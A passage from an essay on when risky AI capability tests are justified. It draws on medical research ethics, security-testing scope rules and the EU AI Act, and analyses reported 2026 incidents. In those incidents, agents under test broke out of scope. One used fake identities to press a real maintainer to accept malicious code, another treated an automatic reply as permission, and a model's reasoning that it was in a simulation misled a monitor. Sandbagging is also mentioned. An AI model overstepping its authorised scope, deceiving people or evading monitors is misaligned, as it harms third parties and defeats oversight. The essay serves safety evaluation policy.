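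But good use of an accident can't justify the test that caused it. On Lazar's account, we judge necessity by the evidence available when the developer acted. If a developer runs a live test to measure a model's hacking ability and the model breaks into a clinic, the developer can't later claim that the test succeeded because it alarmed the government. The alarm was never part of the case for exposing the clinic, unless the developer was aiming for it from the start, in which case it caused the accident on purpose.

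## What do the rules for research on people require?

Medical researchers also expose people to harm to learn something, and they follow rules that settle many questions before an experiment begins. Some of these rules resemble the necessity and success conditions. But they protect people who take part in a study, not outsiders such as a clinic that a model breaks into.

### Necessity and success in the research codes

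After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg tried Nazi doctors for their experiments on prisoners and set out ten principles for experiments on people. The second principle of *The Nuremberg Code* (1949) is that an experiment should promise useful results for society that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". This principle combines a success condition (the experiment promises useful results) with a necessity condition (no other method could supply them).

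The wording makes no allowance for time. Read literally, it forbids the live hacking test, because the developer could get much the same result from the closed network three months later. A researcher could reply that an early result is a different result, which no slower method can provide. That is sometimes fair, as in an epidemic, but the same argument would let any hurried experiment satisfy the rule. Someone still has to judge what the three months are worth, as in Lazar's comparison.

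Researchers should also build on animal experiments and on what they know about the disease. AI testers could similarly start with a weaker model or an easy closed test. Preliminary work can be a poor guide, though. No animal reproduces human dengue accurately, according to Kalimuddin, Waickman and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. When a team in Thailand deliberately infected volunteers with dengue, it chose a weakened strain that it expected to cause only a rash and some virus in the blood. Four of the first five volunteers developed symptoms of dengue, possibly because related viruses had already primed their immune systems. Because the team had started with only five people, the unexpected symptoms affected only four. It had also picked a strain that multiplies poorly in mosquitoes, which made the virus less likely to spread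 to people nearby.

Under the Nuremberg principles, the risk may never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, which seems to rule out counting revenue as a benefit. The scientist in charge must also be ready to stop at any stage if continuing seems likely to injure, disable or kill a participant. A developer can't meet that duty if its AI agents run overnight and staff read the logs only in the morning.

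The current (2024) version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki allows medical research on people only if the importance of the objective outweighs the risks and burdens to participants. Researchers must minimise the risks and keep monitoring them. If the risks outweigh the benefits, or the results are already conclusive, they must consider changing or stopping the study. The American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024) lists a new paragraph requiring researchers to follow the same principles in a public health emergency, even though an emergency can make a result more valuable.

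In the United States, the Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve each study. *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), requires the board to find that researchers have minimised the risks by using procedures that fit sound research design and don't expose participants to risk unnecessarily. The remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce. This is more lenient than the Nuremberg wording, since researchers need not choose a safer method that would spoil the study.

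These criteria would be of little use to the clinics. Under the rule, the board considers risks to the study's subjects but ignores the long-range effects of applying the results. A test could therefore pass even if it endangered outsiders or helped criminals learn a new attack. Most developers would also not have to apply. The University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* ties the criteria to research with a federal connection, and a company testing its own model with its own money usually has none.

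### Equipoise and independent review

A doctor who enters patients in a trial of two treatments lets chance decide which one each gets. That seems to conflict with her duty to give every patient the best care. In 1987, the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed a solution he called clinical equipoise. The trial is acceptable if experts genuinely disagree about which treatment is better, even if the doctor herself has a preference, because nobody then gets treatment that the profession knows to be worse. Once the evidence settles the disagreement, the trial has to stop.

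Equipoise is related to the value of information, since a trial teaches us little if the experts already agree on the answer. It also ensures that people aren't asked to join a trial that is known to be worse for them. A live test gives clinics no such protection, because although experts may well disagree about whether the model can break into a clinic, none of them thinks a clinic is better off within the model's reach.

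Research rules also take the final decision away from the people who want the result. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, an independent committee must approve a study before it begins, and can later suspend it or withdraw approval. Such review is a sensible precaution even in medicine, where participants can refuse to take part. Bystanders to an AI test can't refuse, so they depend on it much more.

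### The case for infecting volunteers

The closest medical parallel to running a risky test to save time is the human challenge study, in which researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers. In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed testing COVID-19 vaccines this way.

A vaccine normally has to pass a large field trial, known as phase 3. Thousands of people receive either the vaccine or a placebo and return to their ordinary lives, and researchers track who falls ill. Many participants take precautions and are never exposed to the virus, so the trial needs a lot of people and a lot of time. In a challenge study, researchers expose every participant to the virus on a chosen day, so around 100 volunteers might be enough. Researchers would first find a dose of the virus that infects most unvaccinated people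 without making them sicker than a natural infection would. They would then give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop and expose them to the virus. To check short-term safety, they would give vaccines that worked to at least 3,000 more people, without deliberately exposing them to the virus.

Eyal and his co-authors thought this could save several months. They cited a model in which the virus might kill 20 million people that year even if countries shielded the elderly and slowed its spread. A vaccine that arrived a few months earlier could save many thousands of lives.

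Eyal and colleagues base their ethical argument mainly on consent. We let volunteer firefighters run into burning buildings and let people donate organs to their relatives, and they argue that adults can likewise accept a risk to their own bodies if they understand it. They didn't think consent was enough, so they also wanted to limit the risk. They would take only healthy people aged 20 to 45, from places where the virus was spreading so fast that many of them would probably catch it anyway. Volunteers would get close monitoring and guaranteed care, even if hospitals were full. The vaccine would protect some of them, and effective drugs might arrive before the study began.

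They also pointed out that a challenge study, though it looks more reckless than a field trial, can expose fewer people to a bad vaccine. If a vaccine made the disease worse, researchers who infected volunteers in small groups, one after another, could discover this early and stop, whereas a field trial would already have vaccinated thousands.

### Objections and the WHO criteria

Earlier challenge studies used diseases such as typhoid, which scientists had studied for decades and could cure with antibiotics. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* contrasts this with COVID-19, for which doctors had no such rescue treatment. Nobody knew the long-term effects of infection either. Opinions differed widely on whether an effective treatment had to exist before a challenge study began, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *How ethically challenging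 are challenge trials*.

Other objections concerned the chance of success. A study of healthy young adults might reveal little about how well a vaccine would work in the elderly, who most needed it, and regulators might not accept the results. Kalimuddin and colleagues report that, as of a symposium in June 2025, dengue challenge data still couldn't serve as the basis for licensing a vaccine, although the regulators present were open to considering them alongside field trials. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argues that a study's social value requires some expectation that people will get the vaccine, not just the possibility that they could. Similarly, in the chain of steps from a fault to a repair, the benefit disappears if nobody acts on the result.

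The objection that proved most important was that preparation took time. Before anyone could test a vaccine, researchers had to manufacture the virus to medical standards, find isolation rooms and get approval. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) gives estimates for this ranging from a few months to more than a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance in May 2020 that neither endorsed nor rejected COVID-19 human challenge studies. *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, 2021) sets out the guidance's eight criteria. A study needed a strong scientific justification, and its potential benefits had to outweigh its risks. *Ethics review of COVID-19 human challenge studies* (Williams, Craig and colleagues, 2022) summarises this requirement as applying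 "particularly in comparison to alternative scientific methods", which is the necessity condition. The other criteria covered public consultation, coordination with regulators, the choice of site, the selection of low-risk participants, review by a specialised independent committee and rigorous consent. The Pan American Health Organization has since published similar criteria for any public health emergency in *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of controlled human infection studies*.

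### The British study

Britain was the first country to go ahead. The government provided £33.6 million, and a specially formed national ethics committee reviewed the plans. According to Williams and colleagues, the committee had twelve expert and six lay members. The organisers included people with no experience of challenge studies so that it wouldn't be biased towards the method.

The estimated risk to volunteers fell a great deal while they waited. In March 2020, figures from China suggested that the virus killed about 0.03% of the young people it infected and put 1% in hospital. For 100 volunteers, this means a 3% chance that at least one dies. When the team at Imperial College London submitted its protocol, it could use British hospital data, which put the risk of death for a 30-year-old with no risk factors 75 times lower, at 1 in 250,000, and the risk of going to hospital at 1 in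 4,902. The difference came largely from better data and stricter selection, though treatment had also improved. But the known long-term risk rose over the same period as researchers learned about Long Covid.

The study enrolled 36 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 30, the first of whom entered on 6 March 2021. If each person's risk of death was 1 in 250,000, as estimated, the chance that any of them would die was about 1 in 7,000. Staff dripped a small dose of virus into their noses. The volunteers then quarantined for at least 14 days in single rooms with air pressure that kept the virus inside. They had daily blood tests and a chest scan on the fifth day, and went home only after two clear daily swabs in a row.

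This study looked for the smallest dose that would infect at least half the volunteers, which later vaccine studies would need, but it didn't test a vaccine itself. Two people turned out to have antibodies already, and 18 of the other 34 became infected. None had a serious adverse event. Hospital Healthcare's *Human challenge study reveals how COVID-19 infection progresses* reports that 89% of those infected had symptoms, which were mostly mild to moderate and peaked after four or five days. Researchers kept following the volunteers for about a year, and *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study* reports small declines in the cognitive test scores of those infected, though it is unclear whether these matter in daily life.

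### The field trials reported first

The dates in Rosenheck's history and the account by Williams and colleagues show how the two routes compared.

| Date | Field trials | Challenge studies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | | Eyal and colleagues publish their proposal |
| 27 July 2020 | Pfizer and Moderna start enrolling for phase 3 | |
| November 2020 | Pfizer and Moderna report efficacy above 90% | British committee first reviews the screening plan |
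| December 2020 | US regulators authorise both vaccines | Committee approves screening |
| February 2021 | US regulators authorise Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | Committee approves deliberate infection |
| 6 March 2021 | | First volunteers enter the study |

Results from the ordinary trials came out nearly four months before researchers infected anyone in the challenge study. By then, the study could no longer speed up the first vaccines, which had been its original justification.

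The proposal was defensible in March 2020, when nobody knew that the first vaccines would work so well or that trials would move so fast. A modest chance of needing a challenge study was enough reason to prepare one, because making the virus and writing a protocol cost money but exposed hardly anyone to risk. Infecting volunteers was a separate decision, and it had to be justified by the evidence available in March 2021.

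The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) kept these decisions apart. It paid for a strain of the virus and had a scientist write a protocol, but Anthony Fauci, the head of its infectious-disease institute, called the studies a "Plan C or D", for use only if too little virus was circulating for field trials to work. Johnson & Johnson also funded a strain, because it had started late and feared that the outbreak would fade before its trial could finish. The outbreak didn't fade, and neither organization infected anybody. A developer could likewise prepare a live test and decide beforehand what would have to go wrong with the closed test before it would run the live one.

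British researchers needed a reason other than the emergency case of 2020 to go ahead. They wanted to study immunity and be ready to test later vaccines. With willing volunteers and such a low risk of death, that seems a reasonable justification for a scientific study. Scientists still use the results, for example in *Pre-existing and early cellular immune factors correlate with functionally complete protection* and *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection*.

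The field trials beat challenge studies partly because the US government spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines. Money can speed up the slower route, so a developer that tells its staff the closed network will take three months should also ask how long it would take with twice as many engineers. Supporters of challenge studies reply that the world was lucky, and Rosenheck agrees that the outcome could have been different. If the first vaccines had failed, a challenge study that was ready to run might have saved many lives.

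Rosenheck also shows that institutions with similar evidence made different choices. The NIH worried that a volunteer's death would damage public trust in vaccines. The head of the company that owned hVIVO, the commercial partner in the British study, told shareholders it was lucky that a competitor didn't want to take the risk. That remark is a good argument for letting someone outside the company make the final decision.

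### Volunteers and bystanders

The British researchers knew exactly who was at risk. The 36 volunteers had passed medical checks and agreed to be infected, and they could leave the study. If one of them had become seriously ill, doctors would have noticed within hours. A developer running a live test can't give clinics any of these protections, because it doesn't know which ones its model might reach, or how many. The figure of 10,000 in the earlier example was invented.

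The clinics are more like the people who lived near the quarantine unit. These neighbors hadn't agreed to anything, and the researchers protected them by keeping infected volunteers in sealed rooms. Eyal and his co-authors counted this isolation as an advantage over other studies, in which participants might infect partners who had not consented. A live hacking test on an open connection is more like infecting the volunteers and letting them travel home, where they could infect others on the way.

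Medical research does sometimes put outsiders at risk, as those other studies show, so the comparison doesn't prove that every live test is wrong.

### Permission to attack a network

Professional security testers have a rule that fits the clinics' situation better. When a client hires them to attack its network, they agree beforehand which systems they may touch. In an opinion piece about the 2026 break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, Simon Blanchette points out that permission to test your own network doesn't cover anyone else's, and that good intentions don't replace permission.

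The rule is easier to apply than a calculation of risks, because a tester only has to check whether a system is on the list. A human tester understands that the job is limited to the listed systems, but Blanchette warns that an AI agent pursuing a goal may treat that limit as another obstacle. The developer therefore has to enforce the list technically, by blocking connections to any system that isn't on it.

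That allows some live tests. If 20 clinics agreed, the developer could let its model attack them and block its access to the rest. The others would still face some risk if the block failed, but far less than on an open connection. However, a clinic can authorise an attack on its own computers but not on a cloud company's servers, and it is doubtful whether it can accept risks on its patients' behalf.

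### Real-world testing under the EU AI Act

European law has rules for trying out AI on real people. Articles 60 and 61 of the AI Act cover tests of certain high-risk AI systems in real-world conditions, such as a system that ranks job applicants. Under Article 60, the provider must submit a plan to a national authority and get its approval, though silence for 30 days can count as approval. The test may last up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Qualified people must oversee it, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. If there is a serious incident, the provider must fix the problem immediately or suspend the test until it has done so. Article 61 requires informed consent from the people taking part, who may leave at any time without giving a reason. (Article 60 makes a narrow exception to consent for law enforcement.)

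Both articles are in the part of the Act that applies from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, but those duties are in a different chapter, so the postponement doesn't appear to affect the rules on testing.

These articles mostly don't apply to frontier models. The articles cover systems with a listed high-risk use, and a general-purpose model has no such use until somebody builds it into one of those systems. If a company used a frontier model to rank job applicants and tested it on real applicants, the articles could apply. Breaking into hospital computer systems isn't a listed use, so they don't cover a test of whether the same model can do that. The developer may have to evaluate that danger under a separate part of the Act, but it won't need an approved plan under Article 60 to do so.

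Extending the articles to hacking tests wouldn't be enough to protect the clinics, because the consent rule covers only people who participate in a test, not a clinic hit by accident. The reversibility requirement would help more. A recruiter can reconsider a rejected applicant, but nobody can undo a theft of medical records, so a developer held to that requirement could hardly ever test on an open connection.

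### Who can stop a risky AI test?

Most hacking tests don't need permission from an outside committee, so the company decides for itself. Its board of directors has the most power, since it can order managers to cancel a test. But directors also have to look after the company's commercial interests, and they may not hear about a test until it has gone wrong.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company with access to its models, staff and records. Unlike an evaluator who only receives the finished model, an embedded evaluator could read the plan for a test in time to object. But unless the agreement with the company includes a veto, the evaluator can only warn managers, or warn the public if the confidentiality terms allow it. METR, for example, had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

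Auditors check whether a company has kept its promises. They can expose a careless test and make another less likely, but they usually arrive too late to stop one. A proposed American law, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of powerful systems to be able to shut them down and to report incidents. Blanchette objects that a shutdown order helps only if the company knows what its model is doing. The order would also come after the test had started, when the clinics were already exposed.

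The British ethics committee could say no before anyone was at risk, and its members didn't work for the researchers. A committee for live AI tests would need the same power and independence. Developers may object that it would be slow, and the British review did take about three months. But the committee approved the screening of volunteers while it was still considering whether to allow the infection. A committee for AI tests could similarly let a developer start closed tests while it considered the live one.

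### What people harmed by a test are owed

The Declaration of Helsinki requires appropriate compensation and treatment for participants harmed by a study. For riskier studies, the Common Rule requires only that researchers tell participants whether compensation or treatment is available. Article 60 of the AI Act leaves providers liable under ordinary European and national law for damage they cause during a test.

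A research volunteer who falls ill knows which study to blame, but a clinic may not know that somebody has broken into its systems. Hugging Face detected its intruder and worked out what had happened, but Blanchette doubts that a small business would have had the tools or records to do so. The developer's first duty is therefore to search its own logs for victims and tell them quickly, so that they can close the breach and warn their patients. It should then pay for repairs, lost income and any injury to patients, without making the clinic prove that the developer was careless, because the developer holds the evidence.

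Before a test, the developer should arrange the money to compensate anyone the test harms. Those who run drug trials in Europe already need insurance or a similar arrangement to cover injured participants. An insurer would want to know how many clinics the model could reach and how much damage it could do there, and a developer that can't answer those questions has no basis for calling the risk small.

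## Can slower, safer work give the same information?

A developer should wait three months for the closed network only if testing there would give it the information it needs. In the numerical comparison of R and S, both tests were for the same fault, though the safer one could miss it slightly more often. Real tests can also differ in what they measure. For example, a simulation may show how often a model tries to deceive a programmer without showing how often a real programmer would be deceived.

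Two sets of hacking tests, whose results AISI published in 2026, help show whether slower, safer work can give the same information. In July, its agents had a live internet connection, while in the study published in September, they worked in a full simulation. In both, some agents attacked targets without permission.

### The live tests in July

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, giving each agent a hacking challenge. Virtual machines kept the agents out of AISI's other systems. As usual in its hacking tests, AISI disabled the developers' classifiers and left the internet connection open, in this case so that the agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that they couldn't, but didn't explain how they could use the internet.

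In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

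The precautions were weak for a test with an open connection. AISI had no real-time monitoring for out-of-scope actions by the agents. General security monitoring picked up unusual outgoing data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped every run within an hour. A mistake in some of the instructions also led the agent to think it could not solve the task within the rules. This may have made the behaviour more likely, but the behaviour also occurred in correctly configured runs. AISI had accepted the risk of an open connection with earlier models, and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had a recent warning, having reported on 21 July that a model in other hacking tests had run code on an outside internet service while trying to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure.

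### The simulation in September

For the September study, AISI ran a security test on GPT-6 Astra before its public release and compared it with two older OpenAI models. AISI disabled the classifiers again, but this time the sandbox had no internet access. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, from the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. The simulation included an outside software project and a reviewer who had to approve changes to its code.

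Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as permission, even after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

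| | Live tests, July | Simulation, September |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Open internet | None, with imitated internet targets |
| Developers' misuse classifiers | Off | Off |
| People the agents dealt with | Real | Imitated |
| What the figures below count | Runs with any unsanctioned action | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 run in 35 (2.9%) | 6.3% of runs |
| Highest rate | Mythos 5, 9 runs in 43 (21%) | GPT-6 Astra, 29.2% of runs |

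GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model with published figures from both studies. Its live rate looks lower, but one case in 35 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 15%, and the two studies counted different things. The figures therefore don't show whether the simulation exaggerated Sol's behaviour or reproduced it accurately.

### What the simulation left out

The simulation reproduced the temptation fairly well, giving the models a hard task, a forbidden shortcut and somebody to deceive. They used many of the same tactics that Mythos 5 had used on real people, but the simulation could not reproduce how those people responded. Punto Informatico describes the simulated reviewer being fooled and approving the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July was suspicious and refused. The 29.2% therefore measures how often Astra went through with an attack in a setting where the attack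 could work, and is a poor guide to how many real projects would be compromised.

The live test is not much better on that point, because it produced one serious attempt on one project. The developer could study reviewers more safely by recruiting some, telling them they may see malicious code, and having them work on a project that nobody uses. They would be more alert than usual, so the results would need some correction, but the developer could test dozens of them.

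Defenders of live testing can also point out that the simulation came after a real incident. AISI said that information from earlier incidents was valuable for this kind of work, and called the detection of entirely new failures an "urgent and open technical question". The simulation's designers would not have included a maintainer if they had not expected agents to invent people and lobby the maintainer.

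That argument is serious but weaker than it seems. AISI opened the connection in July so that agents could download tools, and discovered the deception by accident. A closed environment with a reasonably rich imitation of the outside world would have offered the same opportunities. Anthropic similarly says that its testing before release did not warn it about breaches by its models because it had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a real and a simulated setting and had no permitted solution. After it built such exercises, the behaviour appeared in them often. Still, a live test can reveal behaviour that depends on conditions the builders of a simulation did not think to include.

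Two safe tests can also disagree. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI also found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. AISI's simulation gave the opposite ranking. Both findings may be correct because the tasks were different, but a developer that had run only one of the tests would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model respects limits.

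### Evaluation awareness

Models can often tell that they are in a test. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent worked out AISI's name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test looks safer than it is. But in a hacking test, a model may behave worse if it recognises the simulation, because an attack on an imaginary company hurts nobody. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September results, and we can't tell from the 29.2% alone whether that figure is too high or too low.

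Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and recorded how often each model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In about three-quarters of Mythos 5's harmful runs, its written reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, its reasoning described the computers as real but the people as bots or actors. It never did severe harm while stating that both were real, and the newer models did such harm only after stating that the environment was fake.

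The models were right about that. If they would have held back from real targets, these rates overstate what they would do in the real world. Anthropic adds that an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates further. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its live runs at AISI. The tasks differed too much for a precise comparison, but 82% could be far from the real-world rate.

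The simulation did single out the right model. Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the July actions, and it was the only model to score above 39% in Anthropic's exercise. The ordering of the others is less reliable. Opus 4.7, which had accidentally attacked a real company, scored 22%, slightly below Sonnet 4.6, which was not involved in any of the breaches Anthropic disclosed.

### Live tests can look like simulations

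Live tests don't always avoid this problem, because models often can't tell that a test is live, or don't act as if they can. During its accidental breach, Mythos 5 was on the real internet, although its instructions said it had no access. Anthropic later showed the outputs it had received, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated what it saw as real in only about 1% of its actions. It described the setting as simulated in 72% and didn't address whether it was real in the other 27%. An internal research model showed a similar but smaller gap (66% out of context and 31% in context).

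Anthropic also replayed the run from just before Mythos 5 committed to its attack, changing the model's input. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It went ahead with the attack in about 45% of replays with or without that evidence. Telling it outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated one.

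Mythos 5 may have half known that its surroundings were real and carried on anyway. Anthropic suspects something similar, which it calls biased reasoning. Either way, what the model said about its surroundings did not reliably predict what it would do. That weakens the case against simulations a little, because a model that says "this is only a test" might have acted the same way without believing it. It weakens the case for live tests more. AISI says the evidence is mixed on whether its agents knew they were dealing with real people. In its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" this. So the July runs exposed real people to the agents without establishing how the agents treat people they know to be real.

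In the replays of Opus 4.7, the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, and testers can vary permission in a closed environment as often as they like. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed how often the model acted against it, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

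Replays also have weaknesses, because the model continues from a history in which it or another model has already misbehaved, and another AI model often has to invent the responses. But they let researchers learn more from a past accident without putting anyone else at risk.

### Testing what a model can do

Evaluation awareness matters less in tests of whether a model has an ability, because a success shows the ability whether or not the model detects the test. But a failure can still be misleading, since the model may be underperforming on purpose ("sandbagging").

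AISI published the clearest example in December 2026. Its Zero Energy range imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. The agents started without login credentials and had to gain control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI had turned off the internet for every run.

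The range was easier to attack than a real company in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that it had no human or AI team responding to the attack, no real users and no cloud services, and that AISI had switched off one major Windows protection for technical reasons. A mistake in the set-up also let the agents start closer to their goal than AISI had intended. The result therefore can't show that the models would get past an alert security team, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading it that way.

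The result was still strong enough for the NCSC to tell organisations to reassess their resilience and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. An open connection would have added little to that advice and could have put the same organisations at risk.

### AI help in a biology laboratory

For some questions a live test is unthinkable. Nobody can find out whether an AI model helps beginners make a biological weapon by asking them to make one. Researchers have to use a proxy task, meaning safe work that calls on similar skills, and compare people who have a model's help with people who don't. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call the quantity of interest "harmful capability uplift", the extra harm a person could do with the model compared with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They measure it as a ratio:

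U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A U of 1 means the model made no difference. They also want researchers to test the model alone, to see whether people do more than pass on its answers.

In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind, with 153 novices in a biology laboratory. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without, so U was about 0.8.

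The trial had too few successes to show that AI was no help. The percentages fit 4 successes among 77 people and 5 among 76. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with AI multiplying a beginner's chance of success by anything from about 0.2 to 2.8. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing in such cases. Researchers decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, and claim safety only if the plausible range stays below it. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of a worrying effect. The trial is reassuring by that standard, but it can't rule out that AI doubled a beginner's chance of success.

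The proxy is another source of doubt. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking that results on one safe task predict results on similar ones, with a quarter of the variation explained as a minimum. That seems a low bar for a decision about biological weapons, and nobody can check whether the safe tasks predict results with a real weapon. But an imperfect trial with volunteers is much better than the alternatives, which are guesswork or the opinion of experts, who disagree widely about the danger.

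The trial's main drawback was the time it took. It used models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results came out.

### When late information is still useful

Evidence that an old model is dangerous usually stays useful for much longer than evidence that it is safe. If a model from 2025 had clearly helped novices, a developer would have good reason to expect the same from its successors, unless their safeguards were better. The trial is fair evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices a very large advantage, but it provides little evidence about a model that is far better at biology. The developer should therefore consider which result it expects before deciding that a slow study will come too late.

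Late information also matters for as long as people keep using the model. If the safe test takes three months and the model stays in service for a year, the result can guide nine months of use. If a successor replaces the model after four months, the result can guide only one. When anyone can download a model's weights, the result may stay useful for years, because the developer can't withdraw the model and defenders need to know what attackers have.

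Vaccaro and colleagues propose to save time by forecasting uplift. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how scores on automatic benchmarks relate to uplift, then predict each new model's uplift from its scores. They would run trials with people only as spot checks or when the forecast crosses a limit. This could work for small updates to a model. It is least reliable for a big jump in ability, when the developer most needs an answer. A trial with nine successes also provides very little data for forecasting.

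Much of the delay comes from building the test, which the developer has to do only once. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours. The next model can take the same test right away, so a developer that expects to test several models shouldn't attribute all the building time to testing the first one safely.

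Zero Energy also shows the limit of this argument. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so on its first attempt. Once the best models always solve a range, only how fast or how cheaply they solve it can show which of them is more dangerous. AISI now has to build a harder range, so part of the cost will recur with each generation of models.

Safer work does not always take months, as the September simulation shows. Socket notes that the system card OpenAI published with Astra's launch already described independent tests in which the model attempted simulated attacks of this kind. OpenAI therefore had such results before it released the model, only weeks after the July incident.

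### Judging whether two tests are equivalent

Two tests never give exactly the same information, so requiring identical results would rule out every safer alternative. A safer test is good enough if it can lead the developer to the same decision. The developer can check this in advance by writing down the decision it has to make, the result that would change that decision, and whether the safer test could produce that result and be believed.

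| Decision | Result that would change it | Could a safer test produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to let an agent use the open internet | It attacks out-of-scope targets in more than 1% of runs | Yes, if the simulated rate is far above 1% |
| Whether companies need stronger defences | The model takes over a hardened network | Yes, on a closed range |
| Whether to rely on a monitor | The monitor misses a known attack | Yes, by replaying the record of the attack |
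| How many human reviewers a software project needs | Reviewers often accept malicious code | Partly, with reviewers who have consented |

Anthropic has done the check in the third row by running one of its monitors over the record of the Mythos 5 breach. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning about a simulation misled it. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. The check showed that the monitor needed work and put nobody outside the company at risk.

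The 1% limit in the first row is invented, but it shows how a biased test can still answer a question. Astra's simulated rate of 29.2% would have to be about thirty times too high for its real rate to be below 1%. A developer that doesn't believe this can conclude, without a live test, that Astra is over the limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% is less decisive, because an error of about six times is easier to believe.

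Showing that attacks are rare takes more work. To be 95% confident that a model attacks in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester needs about 300 runs without an attack. AISI's live tests had only 122 runs across seven models, which is far too few. A live test of the right size would expose bystanders 300 times, while the same number of simulated runs would mainly use computing power. Simulated runs would still leave the doubt about evaluation awareness, but 20 live runs without an attack would leave more doubt, since a model that attacks in 5% of runs has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 without attacking.

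Before running a simulation, the developer also has to decide whether it would believe a bad result. If it would dismiss a high simulated rate as an artefact, the simulation can't change its decision, and the developer should say what the simulation is missing. It can often add the missing part without allowing full internet access. For example, it can let agents download tools from a list of approved sites. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations, and after July it began building them into its cyber ranges. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test.

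## Were the tests that reached real systems in 2026 justified?

AISI deliberately left the internet connection open in its July tests. OpenAI and Anthropic thought they were running simulated tests, and found out afterwards that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. Unlike the developer in the clinic example, nobody at either company weighed the risk to strangers against a delay. So we have to judge whether the companies had good reason to think no stranger was at risk.

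Each case involves three decisions: whether to run the test at all, whether to run it with the precautions chosen, and whether to continue after warning signs. A company can be right about some of these and wrong about others.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

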